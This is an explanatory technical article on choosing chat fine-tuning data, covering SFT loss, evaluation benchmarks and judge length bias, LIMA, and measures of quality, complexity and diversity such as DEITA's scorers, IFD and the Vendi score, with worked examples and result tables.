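# Quality, Diversity and Complexity in Chat Fine-Tuning Data: What the Measures Predict and What Filtering Costs

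## Chat fine-tuning data and the problem of choosing it

A chat model is a language model trained to answer people's requests in conversation. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text, which gives it broad knowledge but does not make it answer questions reliably. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the pretrained model to reproduce example responses to instructions. They usually then use preference tuning, which trains the model further on judgements about which responses are better, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, describe SFT as the usual groundwork for RLHF. The more recent *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) also describes SFT followed by reinforcement learning.

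As Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, the example conversations come from paid writers, real users and other language models. Developers can easily gather more examples than they want to train on, and some are much more useful than others. Attempts to pick the good ones mostly rely on quality, complexity and diversity. It is less clear how well measures of these properties predict training results, or whether a filter that raises average quality can make a model worse at other things, notably coding.

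### How supervised fine-tuning works

The basic unit of SFT data is the instruction-response pair, a request and an answer worth imitating. A single-turn chat holds one pair, while a multi-turn chat holds several, and a later request may make sense only after an earlier answer ("now make it shorter"). Before training, a chat template joins each chat's messages into one sequence of tokens and adds special markers where each speaker's turn starts and stops. All the stages after pretraining rely on this formatting, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

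Training then works much as it does in pretraining. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the loss is large when it gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. What changes is where the loss counts. For an instruction x and a response made of tokens y₁ to y_T, the loss is

L = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), with t running from 1 to T.

The sum covers only the response. The model receives the instruction as context but is not trained to predict it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the reasons for this masking: the aim is a model that answers users, and loss on the prompt wastes training signal and can cause the model to memorise prompts. In multi-turn chats, developers can choose which assistant turns to include in the loss. The Mellum 2 developers included every assistant turn for one version of their model. For a second version,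 which reasons before answering, they included only the final turn, and split each conversation into as many as five training samples so that earlier turns would count too.

The model learns to imitate the responses in a dataset, and the instructions determine which situations it is trained on, so a dataset can be flawed in either its responses or its instructions.

### The selection problem

Liu and colleagues put the choice in formal terms. Let X = {x₁, …, xₙ} be the data pool, the full collection of examples. A selection strategy π picks from X a subset S of size m, where m is the data budget. Let Q(S) be the performance of the model after training on S. The best strategy for that budget is the one that maximises Q:

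π* = arg max over π of Q(S), where π selects S from X and S has m members.

Nobody can solve this problem by searching through every possible subset. In their main experiments, Liu and colleagues chose 6,000 examples from a pool of about 300,000, and the number of possible subsets of that size has more than 12,000 digits. Finding Q for just one subset requires fine-tuning and testing a model. Adding up the values of individual examples doesn't give Q either, because each example's value depends on the others in the subset. For instance, a model learns less from the hundredth omelette recipe than from the first. An example's value also depends on the pretrained model.

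Even measurements taken during training can be misleading. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts held-out text, rose as training went on. This is normally a sign of overfitting, but the model's answers improved. They therefore chose by hand which saved version to keep.

Researchers therefore resort to measures that take little compute and can be calculated before any training. They score the examples, select a subset by score, train a model on it, and evaluate the model. A measure is useful if selecting by it raises Q.

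### The tests behind Q

In practice Q is a score on one or more benchmarks, and the choice of benchmark affects which data look good. Seven benchmarks recur in this literature, and two of them use an LLM judge, a language model that grades or compares other models' answers.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories that include writing, roleplay, mathematics and coding. A judge model usually rates each answer from 1 to 10, and the score is the average rating (*SafeTuneBed*, 2025). Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. It was much weaker at checking mathematics. In 20 trials on ten problems, it accepted a wrong answer 14 times without a reference solution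 and 3 times with one.

AlpacaEval uses 805 instructions. For each one, the judge compares the tested model's answer with a fixed baseline model's answer, and the score is the tested model's win rate (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*).

The other five have answers that a program can check:

- HumanEval consists of 164 hand-written Python problems. A solution counts only if it passes the problem's unit tests, of which there are 7.7 on average, and pass@1 is the share of problems solved in a single attempt. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced the benchmark and took the pass@k metric from earlier work. Some wrong programs slip through: *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) reports that extra tests cut single-attempt pass rates by up to 23.1%.
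- GSM8K is a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems, about 1,000 of them reserved for testing, that take two to eight steps of arithmetic. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, graded only the final answer, so faulty reasoning that happens to land on the right number gets full credit.
- IFEval tests obedience to explicit instructions. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, wrote 541 prompts around 25 kinds of instruction that software can verify, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. A strict score takes the response as it stands. A loose score forgives things like stray formatting or an opening pleasantry.
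- MMLU has four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Guessing yields 25%, as Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, note.
- BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) collects 23 reasoning tasks with answers that simple rules can check. Leading models passed 90% on it some time ago, according to Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025), in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, though it can still separate the small models common in selection experiments.

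LLM judges tend to favour longer answers. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and padded each one with a reworded copy of the same list. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, while GPT-4 did so only 8.7% of the time. But GPT-4 models can also favour length. Dubois and colleagues raised a model's win rate on AlpacaEval, which uses a GPT-4 model as the judge, from 22.9% to 64.3% by asking it for detailed answers instead of concise ones.

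They corrected for length with a regression that predicted the judge's preference from the identity of the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. They then set the length difference to zero and calculated the win rate. This narrowed the range of win rates to 41.9% to 51.6%, and raised the correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98. Some of the bias remains after the correction. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports corrected win rates between 23% and 29% for a single model told to write at different lengths.

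More recent judges differ in whether they prefer padded answers. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) measured this preference on a scale from −1 to 1 and found +0.44 for Llama 3.3-70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the judges had a larger bias towards markdown-formatted answers, as high as 0.76.

A model fine-tuned on long responses tends to write long answers. A data-selection measure that mainly picks long responses can therefore raise scores on MT-Bench or AlpacaEval, and so appear to identify quality, without raising scores on HumanEval or GSM8K.

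### Quality, complexity and diversity

Quality is how good an example's response is for its instruction. Complexity, which some researchers call difficulty, is how demanding the instruction is. Diversity is how varied a whole dataset is.

Suppose a user asks for a week of nut-free vegetarian dinners for four, for under 70 dollars, with Thursday's leftovers reused on Friday and everything set out in a table. If the response is just one paragraph praising pasta, the chat is high in complexity and low in quality. A chat that answers a question about the capital of Australia with "Canberra" is low in complexity and high in quality.

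Diversity is a property of a dataset, so neither chat has any on its own. A thousand demanding requests for meal plans, all answered perfectly, make a dataset with high quality, high complexity and very little diversity. One question about French verbs would add diversity to that dataset but almost none to a set of language exercises.

A developer can score each example for quality and complexity in isolation and keep the top m. To select for diversity, the developer has to compare each candidate with the examples already chosen. Because quality is scored in isolation, selecting for it can unintentionally reduce diversity. If the scorer rates one kind of task highly, the top m will consist mostly of that task.

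Liu and colleagues started from the hypothesis that the best datasets are high in quality, diversity and complexity. Papers do not always separate these three in the same way. Xia and colleagues, for example, count complexity as part of quality.

### LIMA and the case for small datasets

Much of the interest in careful selection comes from LIMA, a model that Zhou and colleagues built at Meta AI in 2023, when some instruction datasets contained millions of examples. Their superficial alignment hypothesis is that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment mainly teaches it which format to use with users. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for alignment.

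The researchers assembled 1,000 training examples. Of these, 400 came from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for fiction and 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The researchers wrote the remaining 200 themselves. They wanted the prompts to vary and the responses to share a uniform style. They chose top Stack Exchange answers with strong votes, then dropped any that were shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096, used the first person or referred to other answers. They fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on these examples, with no preference tuning.

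Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers with those of other models on 300 prompts. They generally preferred LIMA to a version of the same LLaMA model trained on the 52,000 examples of the Alpaca dataset. LIMA's answer was equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, but that figure includes ties, which makes LIMA look somewhat stronger. A critical forum post, *MetaAI: less is less for alignment*, points out that the workers preferred LIMA outright in 18% of cases and GPT-4 in 57%. The post also objects that the evaluation included no standard benchmarks, which is a fair complaint given how broad the claim is.

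The smaller experiments in the same paper are more relevant to choosing data. Zhou and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on different datasets and had ChatGPT grade the helpfulness of the models' answers from 1 to 6.

- For quality, they compared 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange examples with 2,000 unfiltered ones. The filtered set scored about half a point higher.
- For diversity, they compared the filtered Stack Exchange set with 2,000 wikiHow articles, which are well written but all answer "how to" questions. Stack Exchange did significantly better.
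- For quantity, they enlarged the filtered Stack Exchange set up to 16-fold. The scores stayed flat.

None of these is a clean test. The quality filter also imposed a minimum length and a style, and an LLM graded the responses, so the half-point difference may not be due entirely to quality. Stack Exchange and wikiHow differ in more than variety, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledged. ChatGPT's helpfulness ratings stayed flat as the quantity of data grew, but those ratings don't measure skill at mathematics or code.

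The original 1,000 examples were all single-turn. When Zhou and colleagues added only 30 multi-turn dialogues and retrained the model, the share of excellent responses in ten test conversations rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46.

Later work supports the weak form of the hypothesis more than the strong one. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* supports the weak form with evidence that a pretrained model can perform strongly with prompting alone. But Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested several model families on objective benchmarks and found that performance in mathematics, coding and instruction following kept rising as a power law in the number of fine-tuning examples. They called the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification".

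Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argue that much of the disagreement over this hypothesis comes from loose definitions. They measure the length of the shortest program that reaches a given performance on a task, counting any training data or weights the program carries but not the pretrained model. About 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance on some tasks, but getting the most out of a model that had only been pretrained typically took megabytes to gigabytes.

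These findings are reasonably consistent. A small, careful set can teach a strong pretrained model to behave like an assistant, and people comparing chat answers mostly notice that behavior. But it does not bring the model to its best performance on particular skills. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) similarly reports that selected subsets improved results on tests of knowledge and answer quality, but training on the full dataset did better on IFEval. Developers have also not cut their datasets to 1,000 examples. Qwen2, a 2024 model family from Alibaba, used more than 500,000, according to Xia and colleagues.

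### The random baseline

A model trained on a selected subset may perform well even if the selection did not help, because any subset of that size might have done as well. The control is a random baseline, a model trained on the same number of examples drawn at random from the same pool. The LIMA experiments included something close to this, a model trained on an unfiltered Stack Exchange sample.

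The pool has to be the same because pools differ so much. Liu and colleagues drew 6,000 random examples from a pool built from the training sets of strong chat models, and the resulting model scored 5.84 on MT-Bench. The same procedure on a weaker pool gave 4.93, which is 0.91 points lower with no selection involved. The number of examples has to match too, because comparing a selected subset with the full pool would mix the effect of selection with the effect of having less data.

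Random selection is harder to beat than it sounds. On pools of about a million examples, nearly all the methods that Xia and colleagues tried struggled to beat it by a significant margin. A large random draw roughly preserves the pool's task mixture (the shares of chat, code, mathematics and other tasks), whereas a scorer that favors one kind of task can select too few examples of the others.

Chance also affects the random-selection baseline. Liu and colleagues report a baseline score for their weaker pool of 4.93 in one set of comparisons and 4.34 in another. Some of that difference may come from the set-up, but it is a reason to distrust a gain of a few tenths of a point over a single random draw.

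## How quality, complexity and diversity are measured

The simplest measures count words, and a computer can apply them to a million examples in minutes. Others require running a language model over each example once or twice, and the most compute-intensive require a strong model to judge every example in the pool. Selection keeps only the highest-scoring examples, so errors among the high scores do the most damage. Every measure below gives high scores to some examples that don't deserve them.

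### Quality

In direct scoring, a language model gives each pair of instruction x and response y a rating g(x, y) on a fixed scale, such as 0 to 5, and the developer keeps every pair with g(x, y) ≥ τ, where τ is a chosen threshold. The developers of AlpaGasus, a 2023 chat model, used ChatGPT to filter the Alpaca dataset this way. The criteria are written in a prompt, so they are easy to change, but the model has to rate every example in the pool. Liu and colleagues found it too expensive to have ChatGPT rate all 300,000 of their examples, so they had it rate a random 50,000. Small open models are now a cheaper option. OpenDataArena's *Model-based Scorers*, the documentation of a project that benchmarks fine-tuning datasets, describes a complexity rater that can run on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3.

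Direct scoring produces many ties. Liu and colleagues show four answers to a request for the title of a book about a political movement, ranging from one sentence to a full paragraph of description. ChatGPT gave all four a score of 4.5. When they asked it to rate the complexity of four versions of a request for a birthday wish, from one plain sentence to a long, detailed specification, it gave 8, 8, 7 and 8. If half the pool has the same rating, a threshold either admits or excludes that whole half, and the ratings can't be used to choose 6,000 examples from within it.

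One way to break these ties is to use the model's probabilities instead of its stated rating. OpenDataArena documents a scorer that prompts a model to judge whether an example is high quality and records the log probability of the answer "yes". Another averages the ratings from 0 to 5, weighting each by the probability a classifier gives it, so a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5 give 4.4. The finer differences between these scores don't necessarily reflect quality.

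A reward model gives a continuous score by design. Developers train it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which people preferred, usually with the loss

−log σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋)),

where r is the reward score, y₊ is the preferred response, y₋ is the other one, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Scoring an example takes one pass through the model and generates no text. Athene-RM-8B, for instance, is a Llama 3 model of 8 billion parameters with an extra layer that outputs a single number.

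This loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Adding 10 to the score of every response to a cooking question would leave the loss unchanged but could move every recipe to the top of a sorted pool. Real reward models are unlikely to be that far off, but their training does little to make scores comparable across prompts, so a single threshold on a mixed pool may partly select by topic. OpenDataArena's documentation also cautions that the ranking means more than the absolute values. Its Athene scorer truncates examples longer than 4,096 tokens from the left, so in a long enough chat it scores an answer without the original question.

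Response length, the number of tokens in the response, takes almost no compute to measure. It serves as a proxy for quality because careful answers tend to contain more detail. However, it ranks a correct one-word answer, such as "Canberra" when the question asks for Australia's capital, far below a rambling wrong one.

Liu and colleagues designed a scorer of their own, Evol Quality, as part of DEITA (Data-Efficient Instruction Tuning for Alignment), their selection method and the models they trained with it. They built the scorer as follows:

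1. They drew 2,000 examples at random from the Alpaca dataset.
2. For each example, they had ChatGPT rewrite the response five times in succession, each time making it more helpful, relevant, deep, creative or detailed. With the original, this gave six versions.
3. They put all six versions into one prompt and had ChatGPT rank and score them.
4. They fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters to predict the score from the instruction and the response.
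5. They ran this small model over the pool.

Making five rewrites and one ranking for each of 2,000 examples takes about 12,000 requests to ChatGPT, compared with 300,000 to rate the full pool directly.

The third step separates examples that direct scoring rates the same. A model that rates a response in isolation has to place it on an absolute scale, and almost any competent response seems to belong near the top. When six responses to the same instruction appear side by side, the model has only their differences to judge, and it has to put them in order. The four book answers that had tied at 4.5 received 2, 3, 4 and 5. The trained scorer then extends this finer scale to examples that have no variants to compare. This assumes that scores are comparable across examples, but a 4 among versions of an easy example need not equal a 4 among versions of a hard one. The scorer can only average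 out such differences over its 2,000 seed examples.

The scale also reflects what the rewriting prompt asked for, which here was depth and detail. In another of Liu and colleagues' examples, the instruction asks for three new lines for a poem, and the highest-scoring response is about three times that length. The trained scorer may have the same bias. The README of the released code, hkust-nlp's *Deita* (2023), demonstrates the scorer on a request for a word to describe a user interface with helpful tooltips. The response, "User-friendly or intuitive UI", is short and adequate, but it scores 2.02 on a scale that goes up to about 6.

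### Complexity

Instruction length is the easiest measure of complexity to compute, but also the most error-prone. For example, "Prove Fermat's last theorem" is four words long but much harder than "Summarise this" followed by a pasted ten-page report, which is thousands of words long.

Perplexity uses the loss of a pretrained model. With L as the summed loss on a response of T tokens, it is

PPL = exp(L / T).

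An average loss of 1.2 per token gives a perplexity of 3.3, and an average of 2.0 gives 7.4. The rationale for the measure is that a response the model predicts poorly contains something it has yet to learn. Calculating perplexity takes one pass over each example. But Liu and colleagues found that examples with high perplexity typically had very short responses. A likely reason is that a long response supplies context that a one-word answer lacks. Ten lines into a recipe, for example, the next word is fairly easy to predict, which lowers the average loss. Typing errors and garbled text also raise perplexity because they are hard to predict.

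Instruction-following difficulty (IFD) tries to correct for responses that are surprising in themselves. It divides the loss on the response given the instruction by the loss on the response alone:

IFD(x, y) = L(y | x) / L(y).

If the average loss on a response is 1.2 with the instruction and 2.0 without it, the IFD is 1.2 / 2.0 = 0.6, so the instruction reduces the loss by 40%. The ratio is close to 0 when the instruction almost determines the response, as with the question about the capital of Australia.

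A value near 1 means the instruction barely helps the model predict the response. The task may be hard, or the response may have little to do with the instruction. A value above 1, such as 2.2 / 2.0 = 1.1, means the response is less predictable with the instruction than without it. The survey *Unleashing the Power of Data Tsunami* treats this as a sign that the instruction and response do not match. The usual selection rule discards examples with values above 1 and keeps those with the highest remaining values, so the examples it selects are the ones closest to the mismatched range.

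Well-known text causes a different error. If the response is a famous speech, the model's loss might be 0.10 without the instruction and 0.09 with it. The IFD is then 0.9, well above the 0.6 of the first example, although the model has almost nothing left to learn from the speech. IFD also takes two passes per example, and it measures difficulty for one model, so the scores need recalculating whenever the model changes. Dividing the perplexities instead of the losses in the first example would give 0.45 instead of 0.6, so a threshold set for one formula can't be used for the other.

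A different approach is to count what a request involves. Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *#InsTag*, had ChatGPT label each query with tags for its topics and intentions, without giving it a fixed list to choose from. This produced more than 100,000 distinct tags, many of them redundant. The researchers cleaned them up in four stages:

- They dropped tags that appeared fewer than 20 times, which left 8,541.
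- They merged differences of spelling and word form, such as "information_retrieval" and "information retrieve", which left 7,157.
- They used embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, to merge tags that meant nearly the same thing, which left 6,587.
- They searched for tags that almost always occurred together, such as "mathematics" and "math problem", and combined them.

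The last stage matters for complexity, which Lu and colleagues define as the average number of tags per query. ChatGPT tended to produce these redundant groups for mathematics and coding, so without merging, such queries would look more complex than they are. To check the tags, the researchers had GPT-4 review 2,000 tagged queries, and it found every tag correct in 96.1% of them. They also trained a smaller model to do the tagging, so that every query doesn't need to be sent to ChatGPT.

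A tag count reflects how many things a request involves, not how hard they are. A request to prove Fermat's last theorem might get two tags, while a request to write a polite email, translate it into French and suggest a subject line would probably get more.

*Tree-Instruct* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) defines an instruction's complexity by the structure of its semantic tree, in which the nodes are the meaningful words and the links connect words that belong together. A language model converts an instruction into such a tree, adds a chosen number of nouns and verbs, and turns the larger tree back into a sentence. In the paper's example, the original instruction is about strategies to curb pollutants in the atmosphere. After the model adds ten nodes, the instruction also covers emissions from factories and vehicles, monitoring with specialised equipment, and the enforcement of regulations.

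Zhao and colleagues used the method to write more complex instructions. Liu and colleagues turned it into a measure by asking ChatGPT to build the tree and return only the number of nodes, so nobody can check the count against the tree. The larger problem is that more nodes mean more words. Adding ten nodes raised the average length of Zhao and colleagues' instructions from 186 to 607 tokens, so sorting by nodes may not differ much from sorting by length.

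Evol Complexity, the other DEITA scorer, follows the same steps as Evol Quality but rewrites the instruction. ChatGPT rewrites each instruction five times, making it harder each time by adding a constraint, asking for more depth, replacing general concepts with specific ones, or requiring more reasoning steps. It then ranks and scores the original and the five rewrites together, and a small model learns to predict the scores from the instruction alone.

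This method scored the birthday requests 1, 2, 4 and 6, where direct scoring had given 8, 8, 7 and 8. The separation is much better, but part of it is spurious. The third version mostly replaces plain words in the second with fancier ones, such as "canines, felines, avians" for "dogs, cats, birds" and "birthday greeting" for "birthday message". The task is no harder, but the score rises from 2 to 4. A scorer trained on such data could learn to rate requests as harder just because their wording is ornate.

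For chats with several turns, Liu and colleagues scored each turn and added the scores. Ten trivial requests at 1 point each therefore total 10, which is more than the maximum of about 6 for a single demanding request.

### Diversity

The type-token ratio, the oldest of the diversity measures here, divides the number of different words or tokens in each example by the total number. The dataset's score is the average over all examples. Long texts repeat words more, so *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning* (Yang, Nan and colleagues, 2025) calculates the ratio on 30 randomly sampled tokens from each example. This deals with length, but a more basic flaw remains because the ratio measures variety within each example, not across the dataset.

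Tag coverage uses the InsTag labels to measure the share of the full tag set that appears in a dataset, so a dataset with 3,300 of about 6,600 tags scores about 0.5. To select data with it, a developer goes through the pool and adds an example only if it has a tag that the selected examples lack. Coverage tends to rise with dataset size, so it is a poor way to compare datasets of different sizes. It also counts a tag the same whether it appears in one example or a thousand.

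The remaining measures use embeddings of whole examples. A common distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity of two embeddings, which is 0 when they point in the same direction and 1 when they are unrelated. The embeddings need to be computed only once, which took Yang and colleagues just under two hours on eight H100 graphics processors for about 396,000 examples. Comparing every example with every other takes further computation, since n examples form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. OpenDataArena's *Heuristic Scorers* gives the count for 1,000 examples as 499,500. For Yang and colleagues' pool, it would be about 78 billion.

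As before, X is the pool and S is the selected set. Here n is the number of examples in S, and d is the distance between two examples.

Mean nearest-neighbour distance takes each selected example, finds the distance to the closest other selected example, and averages:

(1/n) Σ min d(s, s′), where the sum runs over s in S and the minimum over the other members s′ of S.

A high value means that no two examples are close together. It can also mean that the selection contains many outliers, such as pages of corrupted text, which are far from everything else. Yang and colleagues noticed that short examples were often both low in quality and outliers in the embedding space, and they removed every example under 256 tokens before measuring anything.

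Facility location measures how well the selection represents the pool. Its name comes from the problem of placing warehouses near customers:

Σ min d(x, s), where the sum runs over x in X and the minimum over s in S.

When the total is computed from distances, lower is better. Many implementations use similarities instead and replace the minimum with a maximum, so higher is better. Yang and colleagues print the distance form, but their values evidently come from the similarity form. The calculation compares every pool example with every selected one, which takes 1.8 billion comparisons for a pool of 300,000 and a selection of 6,000. Searching for the selection with the best total takes far more computation. Facility location also measures how well the selection covers the pool as it stands, so if 90% of the pool is small talk, the total depends mostly on how well the selection covers small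 talk.

Partition entropy starts by dividing the pool into K clusters of similar examples. If pₖ is the share of the selection that falls in cluster k, the entropy is

−Σ pₖ log pₖ, summed over the K clusters.

The entropy of the cluster shares is 0 when every example comes from one cluster and reaches its maximum, log K, when all K clusters have equal shares. It is easy to calculate once the examples are clustered, but it depends on the choice of K and is unaffected by differences within a cluster. Equal shares are not always desirable, because they give a cluster of near-identical greetings as many examples as a cluster of varied programming problems.

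The Vendi score estimates how many distinct examples a dataset effectively contains. Write the similarity between each pair of selected examples in an n-by-n table, with 1 for the similarity of an example to itself. Divide every entry by n and find the eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ, which then add up to 1. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ).

If all n examples are identical, one eigenvalue is 1, the rest are 0, and the score is 1. If no two examples are similar, every eigenvalue is 1/n and the score is n. Finding the eigenvalues directly takes time proportional to n³, so it is practical for a few thousand examples but not for several hundred thousand. Yang and colleagues used a variant, (Σ √λᵢ)², that gives more weight to rare kinds of examples.

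They also tested all these measures except tag coverage on datasets of 10,000 examples made from copies. The table compares a random draw of 10,000 examples with 5,000 examples that each appear twice, and with one example repeated 10,000 times.

| Measure | 10,000 different examples | 5,000 examples, twice each | One example, 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-token ratio | 0.870 | 0.871 | 0.887 |
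| Mean nearest-neighbour distance | 0.606 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Facility location (similarity form) | 299,000 | 297,000 | 125,000 |
| Partition entropy (in bits, 1,000 clusters) | 9.80 | 9.72 | 0 |
| Vendi score (variant) | 1,610 | 992 | 1 |

The type-token ratio is highest for the dataset with no diversity. Nearest-neighbour distance collapses once each example has a duplicate, even though 5,000 different examples remain. Facility location and entropy barely change when half of the variety is lost. The Vendi score gives the most sensible result here, falling by about 40%. The Vendi figures in the table are the published ones divided by 10,000. Yang and colleagues report about 10,800 for the single repeated example, where the standard definition gives 1, so they probably skipped the division by n.

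Embedding-based values also depend heavily on the model that produced the embeddings. For random draws from the same pool, the mean nearest-neighbour distance was 0.606 with LLaMA-3-8B embeddings and 0.286 with Qwen-2.5-7B embeddings. A value from one paper therefore can't serve as a target in another project unless both use the same embedding model.

### A worked example of disagreement

The distance and distribution measures can disagree even when nothing is duplicated. Imagine a pool of eight examples whose embeddings are just positions on a line: 0, 1, 2, 3, 10, 11, 12 and 13. They form two clusters, which could be four cooking questions and four coding questions. The data budget is four, and there are three candidate selections:

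- A = {0, 1, 2, 3}, which is all of the first cluster
- B = {0, 3, 10, 13}, the two ends of each cluster
- C = {0, 1, 10, 11}, two neighbours from each cluster

| Measure | A | B | C | More diverse if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean nearest-neighbour distance | 1 | 3 | 1 | higher |
| Partition entropy (natural log) | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | higher |
| Total distance from pool to selection | 34 | 4 | 6 | lower |
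| Vendi score | 1.6 | 2.7 | 2.2 | higher |

In A, every example has a neighbour 1 unit away, so the mean is 1. All four come from one cluster, so the entropy is 0. The first four pool examples are selected, so they add nothing to the total distance. The other four are 7, 8, 9 and 10 units from the nearest selected example, at position 3, for a total of 34. In B, the unselected examples at 1, 2, 11 and 12 are each 1 unit from a selected one, for a total of 4. In C, the unselected examples at 2 and 12 are 1 unit away and those at 3 and 13 are 2 units away, for a total of 6.

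B ranks first or joint first on all four measures, but C's rank depends on the measure. C is no better than A on nearest-neighbour distance, because every example in C has a close neighbour. It is as good as B on entropy, because its two clusters have equal shares. It is slightly worse than B and far better than A on total distance. Developers therefore have reason to accept C if they mainly want to include both cooking and code, but to reject it if they mainly want to avoid redundancy. Yang and colleagues propose a measure, NovelSum, that is meant to account for both aims.

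The Vendi scores here use the similarity function e^(−d/10). With e^(−d), which fades ten times as fast with distance, they become 3.6, 4.0 and 3.7. The order of the selections is the same, but the four adjacent examples in A now count as 3.6 distinct examples instead of 1.6. The data don't determine which similarity function is right.

### How DEITA combines the three

DEITA uses all three properties in one short algorithm:

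1. Give each example a quality score q and a complexity score c from the two trained scorers.
2. Sort the pool by the product s = q × c, highest first.
3. Take the next example in the list and find its nearest neighbour among the examples already selected, using embeddings from LLaMA-1 13B.
4. Skip the example if it is nearly a duplicate of that neighbour. Otherwise, add it.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the selected set has m examples.

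Multiplying quality (q) by complexity (c) strongly penalises a low score on either, but a high score on one can still make up for a lower score on the other. A mediocre answer to a demanding request (q = 3, c = 4) scores 12 and ranks above a very good answer to a simple one (q = 5, c = 2), which scores 10.

In the paper's version of step 4, Liu and colleagues define d as the cosine distance to the nearest selected example and add a candidate when d is below 0.9. Read literally, this rule accepts near-duplicates and rejects the examples most unlike those already selected, which is the opposite of its stated purpose. Liu and colleagues probably meant d to be a similarity, so that the filter accepts anything less than 0.9 similar to its nearest neighbour. Yang and colleagues describe the filter as accepting examples whose similarity to everything selected is below a threshold. The hkust-nlp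 README is consistent with both readings, since it lists only a default threshold of 0.9 and a "cosine" metric.

The ambiguity matters in practice. Argilla's *DeitaFiltering*, an independent implementation in a data-generation library, keeps the word "distance" but reverses the inequality, so it accepts an example only if its distance is at least 0.9. This filter is far stricter because it requires a similarity of at most 0.1. With the LLaMA-3-8B embeddings that Yang and colleagues used, even a method that repeatedly picks the most distant remaining example reached a mean nearest-neighbour distance of only 0.86 over 10,000 examples, so a developer using similar embeddings might never fill the data budget. Argilla's code also measures the distance to the nearest neighbour in the whole input instead of the selected set, so if two examples are identical, the filter drops both.

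Even on the sensible reading, DEITA's diversity filter only removes near-copies. It sets no minimum for any kind of task, so 6,000 essays on different subjects could still fill the entire budget.

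## Experiments that select on one measure at a time

A measure can be wrong about individual examples and still yield a good training set, so researchers test measures by training models on the data selected with them. In the usual experiment, they change only the measure and keep the data pool, amount of training data, pretrained model and training settings fixed. They then compare each resulting model with one trained on a random sample from the same pool.

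If selecting by a measure beats random selection by more than chance would produce, ranking by that measure helps, at least for that pool, budget, model and benchmark. But the property the measure is named after may not have caused the gain. The examples with the highest "quality" scores may also have the longest responses, the most turns or a particular kind of task, and any of these could be responsible. The amount of text can also vary even when the number of examples is fixed, since 6,000 long conversations contain far more tokens than 6,000 short ones.

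One way to separate two correlated measures is to remove the examples that score highest on one and rank the rest by the other. *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning* (Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano, 2026) did this and found that some of the apparent benefit of responses close in meaning to their prompts came from the responses' length relative to the prompts. Most of the experiments below did not include this check.

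### DEITA's controlled studies

Liu and colleagues tested about a dozen measures this way while developing DEITA. They fine-tuned LLaMA-1 13B, a model from early 2023, on 6,000 examples at a time, and GPT-4 graded the results on MT-Bench. The strong pool had about 300,000 examples from ShareGPT, UltraChat and WizardLM, datasets that had already produced good chat models. The weak pool had 100,000 examples from Alpaca, Dolly, OpenAssistant and FLAN. FLAN consists of older language tasks rewritten as instructions.

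| Measure | Strong pool | Weak pool |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 5.84 | 4.93 |
| Evol Complexity | 6.27 | 5.57 |
| InsTag complexity (number of tags) | 6.18 | 4.98 |
| IFD | 5.91 | 2.46 |
| Instruction length | 5.89 | 4.00 |
| Perplexity | 4.06 | 1.89 |
| Evol Quality | 6.19 | 5.67 |
| Response length | 5.94 | 5.65 |

Selecting for quality helps more in the weak pool, presumably because that pool has many more bad examples to avoid. Evol Quality beats random selection by 0.74 points there and by 0.35 in the strong pool. Selecting by response length requires no ChatGPT calls or trained scorer, and it gains almost as much in the weak pool, 0.72 points, but only 0.10 in the strong pool. The trained scorer therefore seems worth using mainly on data that is already good, and its lead over length there, 0.25 points, is small enough that the experiment needs repeating.

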